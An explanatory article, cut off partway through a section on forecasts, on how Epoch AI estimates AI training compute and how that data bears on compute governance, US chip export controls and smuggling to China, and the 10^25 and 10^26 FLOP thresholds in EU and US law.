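# Epoch AI's Compute Data in AI Governance and Training-Compute Thresholds

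## How does Epoch AI estimate the compute used to train a model?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments use it to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and US Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, set one of 10^26. Developers often don't disclose the number, so much of what the public knows comes from outside estimates, especially Epoch AI's.

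Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute dating from 2021, maintains a public database of machine-learning models going back to 1950. The database began as the dataset behind a 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which split the field's history into the years before deep learning, the deep-learning years from about 2010, and a period of much larger models from about 2015. According to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields, the database covers 3,731 models, but only 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute.

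Epoch marks 1,128 of the models as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts a model as notable if it has a state-of-the-art result, more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a training cost of at least $1 million and at least 1% of the record, or comparable historical importance. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and models that companies never reveal are missing.

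### Operations, speed and the stages of training

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Thresholds for models are also set in FLOP. Chip makers advertise FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. A small cluster that runs for a year can reach the same FLOP total as a large one that runs for a month.

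According to the *Estimation* page of its documentation, Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. It counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, even though chips perform 16-bit operations faster.

Epoch adds together the compute used in pre-training and post-training, gives an operation in either stage the same weight, and leaves out inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Post-training then shapes what the model can and will do. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*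 as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

### Counting operations from parameters and data

Epoch prefers to count the operations directly when a developer has published enough to allow it. The count starts from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. As one token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4 FLOP. That gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

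Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer runs through the same data more than once, each repetition counts again.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released with its weights and its main training details, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI gives this figure in its 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, and it is nearly four times the EU threshold. Epoch's layer-by-layer count for the original 2017 transformer, the design from which today's language models descend, is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, so Meta's model took about five million times as much compute.

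For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, Epoch counts only the active parameters in the formula. Otherwise the method has few weak points, because it does not depend on what chips the developer had or how well they ran. But it requires parameter and token counts, which many leading companies no longer publish.

### Working from chips and time

The second method estimates compute from the hardware used. Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and by each chip's peak speed, then multiplies the result by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved. Chips fall well short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. In large training runs, utilisation is typically 30 to 50%.

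Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 V100-days of training, where a V100-day is one day of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Multiplying these figures by a utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI did not state the number format or the utilisation, so Epoch inferred the format from the date and the size of the company, and assumed the utilisation. A utilisation of 0.5 would have raised the estimate to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

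For a well-documented model, the two methods agree closely. Epoch estimated the training compute of Llama 2-70B, an earlier Meta model, both ways. It got 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the parameter formula. The 9% gap is negligible for most regulatory purposes.

The hardware method is unreliable when training is poorly documented. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week on one V100 but not the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Reinforcement learning is a newer source of error, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which is inference work and keeps chips less busy. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute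 spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training when they converted FLOP into dollars for two Chinese developers. An outsider who knows only the total chip-hours and applies the usual 30 to 50% utilisation to all of them will therefore tend to overstate the compute of a model with a long reinforcement-learning stage.

### Inferring compute from test scores

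When a developer discloses neither the data nor the hardware, Epoch uses imputation, inferring the compute from the model's scores on standard tests (benchmarks), which correlate with compute. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the undocumented model's score. The final estimate is the median of these results.

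Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, improves every year. A recent model can therefore match an older one's score with less compute, and a curve that Epoch fitted to older models will overestimate the recent model's compute. Epoch tried to limit this error by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, and its true compute was probably lower than the curve implied. Epoch did impute figures for two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10^25 FLOP) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP).

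Epoch AI tested imputation on models whose compute it already knew. It left each model out of the curve-fitting, then estimated that model's compute as though it were undocumented. In one round, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
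| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

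On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The test included only seven comparisons, all involving models with published weights, so it can't directly show how well imputation works on models from secretive developers, which are the ones Epoch needs it for. Still, an error of about a factor of two is respectable for a method that uses only benchmark scores, and it is small enough to distinguish a 10^23 FLOP model from a 10^25 FLOP one.

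### Estimates close to a legal line

Imputation is not accurate enough to classify models near a threshold. Suppose it puts a model at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. If the estimate is off by the average factor of 2.2, the true figure could be as low as 0.36 × 10^25 or as high as 1.8 × 10^25. If it is off by a factor of 5.0, the upper end of the error interval, the true figure could be as low as 0.16 × 10^25 or as high as 4 × 10^25. In the test, the known compute was below 10^25 in five of the seven comparisons, but the imputed figure was above 10^25 in two of those five (Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model).

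Conversely, an estimate imputed from benchmark scores would have to reach about 5 × 10^25 FLOP before the scores alone were enough to conclude safely that a model had crossed the threshold. Epoch's estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch also uses other evidence that can help, such as what a company has said about its costs and how many chips it owns.

Epoch's 2025 list included 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch identified another 22 that it believed were below the line but could not confidently rule out. It rated only nine of its estimates for the 33 as high-precision, and for eight models it gave no number. Those eight include OpenAI's o1 and o3, which are "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. The extra inference compute raises their scores, so the scores can't be used to estimate training compute in the usual way. Epoch included them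 because they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had the hardware for a training run above 10^25 FLOP. This reasoning is sensible, but it is hardly enough evidence for a regulator to impose a fine.

Epoch AI labels each record in its database "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning that the 90% interval extends a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in either direction from the estimate. The label is based on whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, usually compute. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate in the documentation.

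### What the totals leave out

In an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explains that its totals exclude "ancillary" computation, such as generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, synthetic data accounted for about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. The EU AI Act counts this kind of computation, so even an accurate Epoch total can be lower than the total counted under the Act.

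Distillation raises a similar problem because it trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and counting only the student's training run leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, also take compute to build and run, and the usual count of pre-training plus post-training leaves out that compute.

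A model's training total leaves out the research that comes before the final run. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with companies' total spending on research and development compute, using stock-market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up 9.6% of spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat larger, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Leaving out failed experiments is reasonable for a rule that applies to a particular model, but the training total does not measure how much computing power a company needs to reach the frontier.

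### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's best-known finding is the growth rate of training compute, which it put at 4 to 5 times a year in 2025. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used 4.6 to project future model counts. The 5 November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI* gives a rate of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Because that interval includes 4.6, the higher figure is not evidence of a speed-up. Growth has come from running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The trend in training compute for the five largest models at any time has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

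This trend is much more reliable than the individual estimates. With compute growing 5-fold a year, an error of a factor of 2.2 in one model's compute amounts to about six months of growth, and random errors of that size largely cancel out over a 10,000-fold rise. Errors in the same direction would not cancel out, and the measured growth rate will be too high if outsiders overstate the compute of recent, secretive models by more than they overstated that of older ones. Five of the seven errors in Epoch's own test of imputation were overestimates.

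## Why govern AI through computing power, and what does the data say about export controls?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses that fact to make the best-known case for compute governance, which means using access to computing power, or information about it, to pursue AI policy goals. The paper's 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere.

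Their argument begins with the technical inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and compute. General performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. The paper reports that training compute grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years, which works out to about 4.5 times a year, in line with Epoch's figure of 4 to 5. The two figures aren't independent, because the paper cites Epoch researchers on the history of training compute, the growth of datasets and the progress of algorithms, and Heim also co-wrote the 2022 paper behind Epoch's database.

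### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms also matter, but anyone who has them can easily copy them.

Computing power is detectable because large-scale training needs a big data centre that draws a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. An outsider can see the building, though not what the chips inside are computing.

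Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. A seller can refuse to supply one, and a chip in one company's rack is not available to another. By contrast, once a trained model's weights (its parameters) leak, nobody can recover every copy.

The authors also say that compute is easy to measure, report and verify. That is true for a developer or a cloud company, which can count its own chips and the hours they run, but much less true for outsiders, as the errors in Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores show.

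Finally, a few firms dominate the key steps of chip production. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these firms can affect nearly every AI developer in the world without finding each one.

### What governments could do with it

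The paper proposes using compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what. For example, governments could require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs. The paper also lists estimating developers' capabilities from public information about their compute, a method that needs no new law. Epoch already does much of this work.

Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what. Governments already do this when they subsidise computing time for researchers outside the big technology companies.

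Enforcement would use the hardware itself to make developers follow rules. One idea is to build chips that can connect to only a limited number of others. Because the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, this would physically limit the size of a run.

The authors disagree about which of these measures are desirable and say that some still need fundamental research. They also concede serious risks. Monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and control over compute could concentrate power. Better algorithms and chips could make the controls less effective, some narrow models are dangerous despite needing little compute, and restrictions give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own. The authors therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technologies. These limits are sensible,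 but they do little about smuggling or domestically made chips, which have become the main problems for US export controls, the largest real attempt at compute governance.

### What the chip rules measure

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rules apply to chips based on their speed, not on how much training anyone does with them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main limit is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, has a TPP of about 15,800.

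The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing speed but had slower connections. Commerce closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test and adding one for performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had a much slower processor but fast memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes both chips as designed to fit under the limits. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, before Commerce required a licence for them in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

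In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have extended licensing worldwide. Close allies would have had largely free access to chips, and China would have had none. Most other countries were in a middle tier, capped at 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Data-centre operators in those countries could have exceeded the cap with special authorisation, which required cloud companies to submit plans to limit Chinese equipment in their facilities.

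The framework would also have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110. Models with openly published weights were exempt. The control on weights was the framework's weakest part by the reasoning of Sastry and colleagues, because weights are a file, which is far harder to hold back than a chip.

Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Most of it remained in the regulations until a new interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. That rule formally removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

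The new rule deals mainly with rented chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Chinese companies had been legally using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. Exporters now need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

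Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for a single model. So the limit is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a leading model at one foreign site, if exporters know who the customers are. A company could still rent smaller amounts at several unlinked sites, which would be enough for many experiments and running finished models.

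The rules could easily change again. Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes US policy as divided between making deals with China and strict enforcement, with something in between as the more likely outcome.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs records and data on domestic chip production, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch count of known chip clusters, as of May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The methods differ too much to treat the drop from 15% to 10% as a trend, but both show a very large American lead.

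Export controls only partly explain the gap in AI compute between American and Chinese companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they would probably have outspent Chinese companies whatever the rules. Epoch's data measures the gap but not how much the controls widened it.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They bought high-resolution satellite images, counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, and calculated how much heat those units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. They used estimates of Huawei's chip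 sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

The estimate for the Huawei site was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity. Even at the top of the interval, the Huawei site would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

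The study supports the claim that compute is detectable, since a small team without access to the site could find it and estimate its size. But the estimate is imprecise, with the top of the interval almost four times the bottom, and a satellite image cannot show what Huawei's customers are training.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about a third of China's total AI compute and 3% of the world's.

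This figure combines two estimates. For the first, Epoch collected cases of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false or overstated allegations, then scaled up the result on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000.

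Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. The detection rate is largely a guess, and Epoch allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

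The Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk have published similar estimates, but these are not fully independent of Epoch's, because Epoch took some of its assumptions about dealers from the Center and ChinaTalk built on the same work. Trade statistics are more independent evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the ratio of power to computing in OpenAI's data centres in 2025, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is higher than Epoch's median. Large-scale smuggling is well established,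 though its exact size is uncertain.

Access to chips is harder to restrict in practice than in theory. Without smuggled chips, China's share of world compute at the end of 2025 would have been 6 or 7% instead of about 10%. Counting chips by country leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

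### Do the controls hold Chinese AI back?

The best evidence for the controls is how far China is from replacing foreign chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million, and its flagship is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's chips will provide roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because China cannot buy the lithography machines that make the densest chips and probably won't have its own until after 2030. These machines are far harder to smuggle or rent than chips, so the controls on them look the most durable.

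Loosening chip controls would therefore add substantially to China's computing power. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would also exceed China's stock at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to about two million H100s.

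But having much less compute has not left Chinese models far behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. China has a seventh of America's compute. If capability depended only on the size of training runs, and those runs grew fivefold a year, that gap would mean a delay of about fourteen months.

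Export controls at their present strength do not keep Chinese developers below the thresholds in American or European law. One reason is that a country can be short of compute overall and still have enough for a few large training runs. If the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia worked as one cluster at 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

Chinese developers can also improve their algorithms without much hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training advances used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the original papers. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster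 ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

That conclusion is probably right for the period the study covers, but it may not last. The estimates include only published experiments, not the failed attempts and follow-up tests that take up much of a leading company's research compute. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and the private methods of closed developers. Among advances that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical advance in 2028 will need about 10^24 operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Chinese companies could still run experiments of that size, but each could try fewer ideas at once than an American rival.

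A shortage of compute probably matters more for running models than for training them, because serving each additional user takes more chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Lower prices and free models explain some of that difference, so it is only weak evidence that a shortage of chips limits the Chinese firms' revenue.

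## Where did the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds come from, and how many models do they cover?

Export controls restrict who can buy chips. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds apply later, when a developer uses its chips for a very large training run. Crossing a threshold is legal, but the developer must then give a government information and, under the stricter laws, do safety work as well.

### Executive Order 14110

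The first of these rules was *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests (organised attempts to find a model's flaws).

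In 2023 nobody knew how to tell reliably which models fitted that definition. The order left the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions, and until it did so, three numbers applied:

- 10^26 operations for training any model
- 10^23 operations for training a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second, at peak, for a computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking

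The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, which fits Sastry and colleagues' warning about small but dangerous models. The cluster threshold covered hardware whether or not anyone had trained a large model on it. It corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, and at 40% utilisation such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, dates the first cluster of 100,000 H100s, xAI's in Memphis, to July 2024.

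President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out a month later, so the order's general threshold never applied to a released model that Epoch knew of. But the reporting duty also covered planned and ongoing training, so it could have applied to Grok-3 during its development.

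A federal order in June 2026 took a different approach. According to DLA Piper (2026), agencies will use a classified test of cyber capabilities to identify "covered frontier models", and developers will work with the government under a voluntary framework.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's rule has more legal force and allows more exceptions to its compute threshold. The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video.

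The Act places heavier duties on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse. Open-source models in this class lose their usual exemptions.

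A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues suggest notifying when the developer commits chips to the final pre-training run. By then the developer can estimate the total compute with confidence and has not yet used most of it.

The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, based on criteria that include the number of users. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act,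 a form of secondary legislation.

The Act counts computation from all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This rule is hard to apply in some cases, such as merged models. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, though they admit a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

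Companies that modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, and very few companies that adapt the model will come close to using that much.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So far the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to use its formal powers only when those discussions are not enough.

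### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the 10^26 threshold from the revoked federal order. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

SB 53 adds a revenue test, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Smaller companies with a frontier model have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

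New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same compute threshold and revenue test, and both take effect at the start of 2027. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

The revenue test will matter more as computing gets cheaper. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates that a training run would cost about $10 million at 10^25 operations and $104 million at 10^26. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed rented H100s at $2 an hour, 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, then added 50% for failures and bugs. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, the median rate in Epoch's forecasts, the larger run will cost about $28 million by 2029. A start-up could afford that, but its low revenue would still exempt it from the heaviest state duties.

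### Why these numbers?

One reason to use a numerical threshold is legal certainty. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that rules covering only some models need clear criteria, since a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them. This explains why lawmakers wanted a numerical threshold, but not why they chose 10^25 or 10^26.

The best evidence for how the 10^26 threshold was chosen is second-hand. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a White House briefing before the order's release, told TIME that an official had described the threshold as high enough to leave out current models but low enough to catch the next generation (*Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, 2023). Epoch's figures, as reported by TIME, are consistent with this account. Epoch estimated that GPT-4, the most capable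 public model at the time, had used about a fifth of that much compute, and that compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, a model using five times as much compute as GPT-4 was a little over a year away.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture "the most advanced models", but doesn't explain why it was set there rather than at, say, 3 × 10^25. It cites Epoch only for the cost of such a training run, which it puts at tens of millions of euros. Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission, say only that the number was "likely" meant to capture models on a par with the most advanced ones when the Act was drafted. One of those colleagues, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla, would have been well placed to know if Epoch had supplied the number.

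None of these sources credits Epoch with either threshold, and the executive order gives no source for its figures. Epoch may still have influenced the drafters, because anyone who wanted a threshold just above GPT-4 needed an estimate of GPT-4's compute, and Epoch's was the obvious public one. But the White House could have asked OpenAI directly. Both thresholds are also round powers of ten, so any estimate for GPT-4 between 10^25 and 10^26 would have led to the same two numbers.

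Governments and their advisers later used Epoch's data to judge the effects of the thresholds. Sevilla's study for the Commission used the data to forecast how many models the EU rule would cover, and recommended a higher threshold. An official from the UK's science and technology department gave "support and input" to Epoch AI's own forecast.

### How many models are above the lines?

In March 2024 Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected. He argued that many companies had already spent $10 million on a training run, but very few had spent $100 million. He guessed that Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, was above the EU threshold.

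That prediction has held up well. The 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. The other 14 came from nine companies, including the Chinese developers ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Mistral was the only European developer, with two models. Epoch estimated Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, too close to the 10^25 threshold to be sure the model exceeded it.

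The newest entries on that list date from mid-2025, so it leaves out more than a year of releases. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. Adding those to the 33 suggests a rough estimate of well above 50 by now.

Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26. Epoch's 2025 list had two: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (high confidence), and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative). Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 ran from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may not have crossed the threshold. Grok 4, which is above 10^26, came later. Other leading models may have used less compute than outsiders assume. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute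 had typically been too high.

The number of models above a compute threshold also differs from the number a law covers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) point out that EU law does not apply to a model available only in China, for example, and that a company could add to the total by modifying a model. They were unsure whether video generators counted as general-purpose models. The Commission's later guidelines suggest they do, which would add OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo from Epoch's list.

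### Forecasts to 2030

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. It first calculated the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on the computing cluster, hardware speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It then took the historical distribution of models' training compute relative to the largest run and adjusted it for the number of models it expected within a factor of ten of that run. Finally, it sampled each year's expected number of models from that distribution and counted those above 10^26 FLOP.

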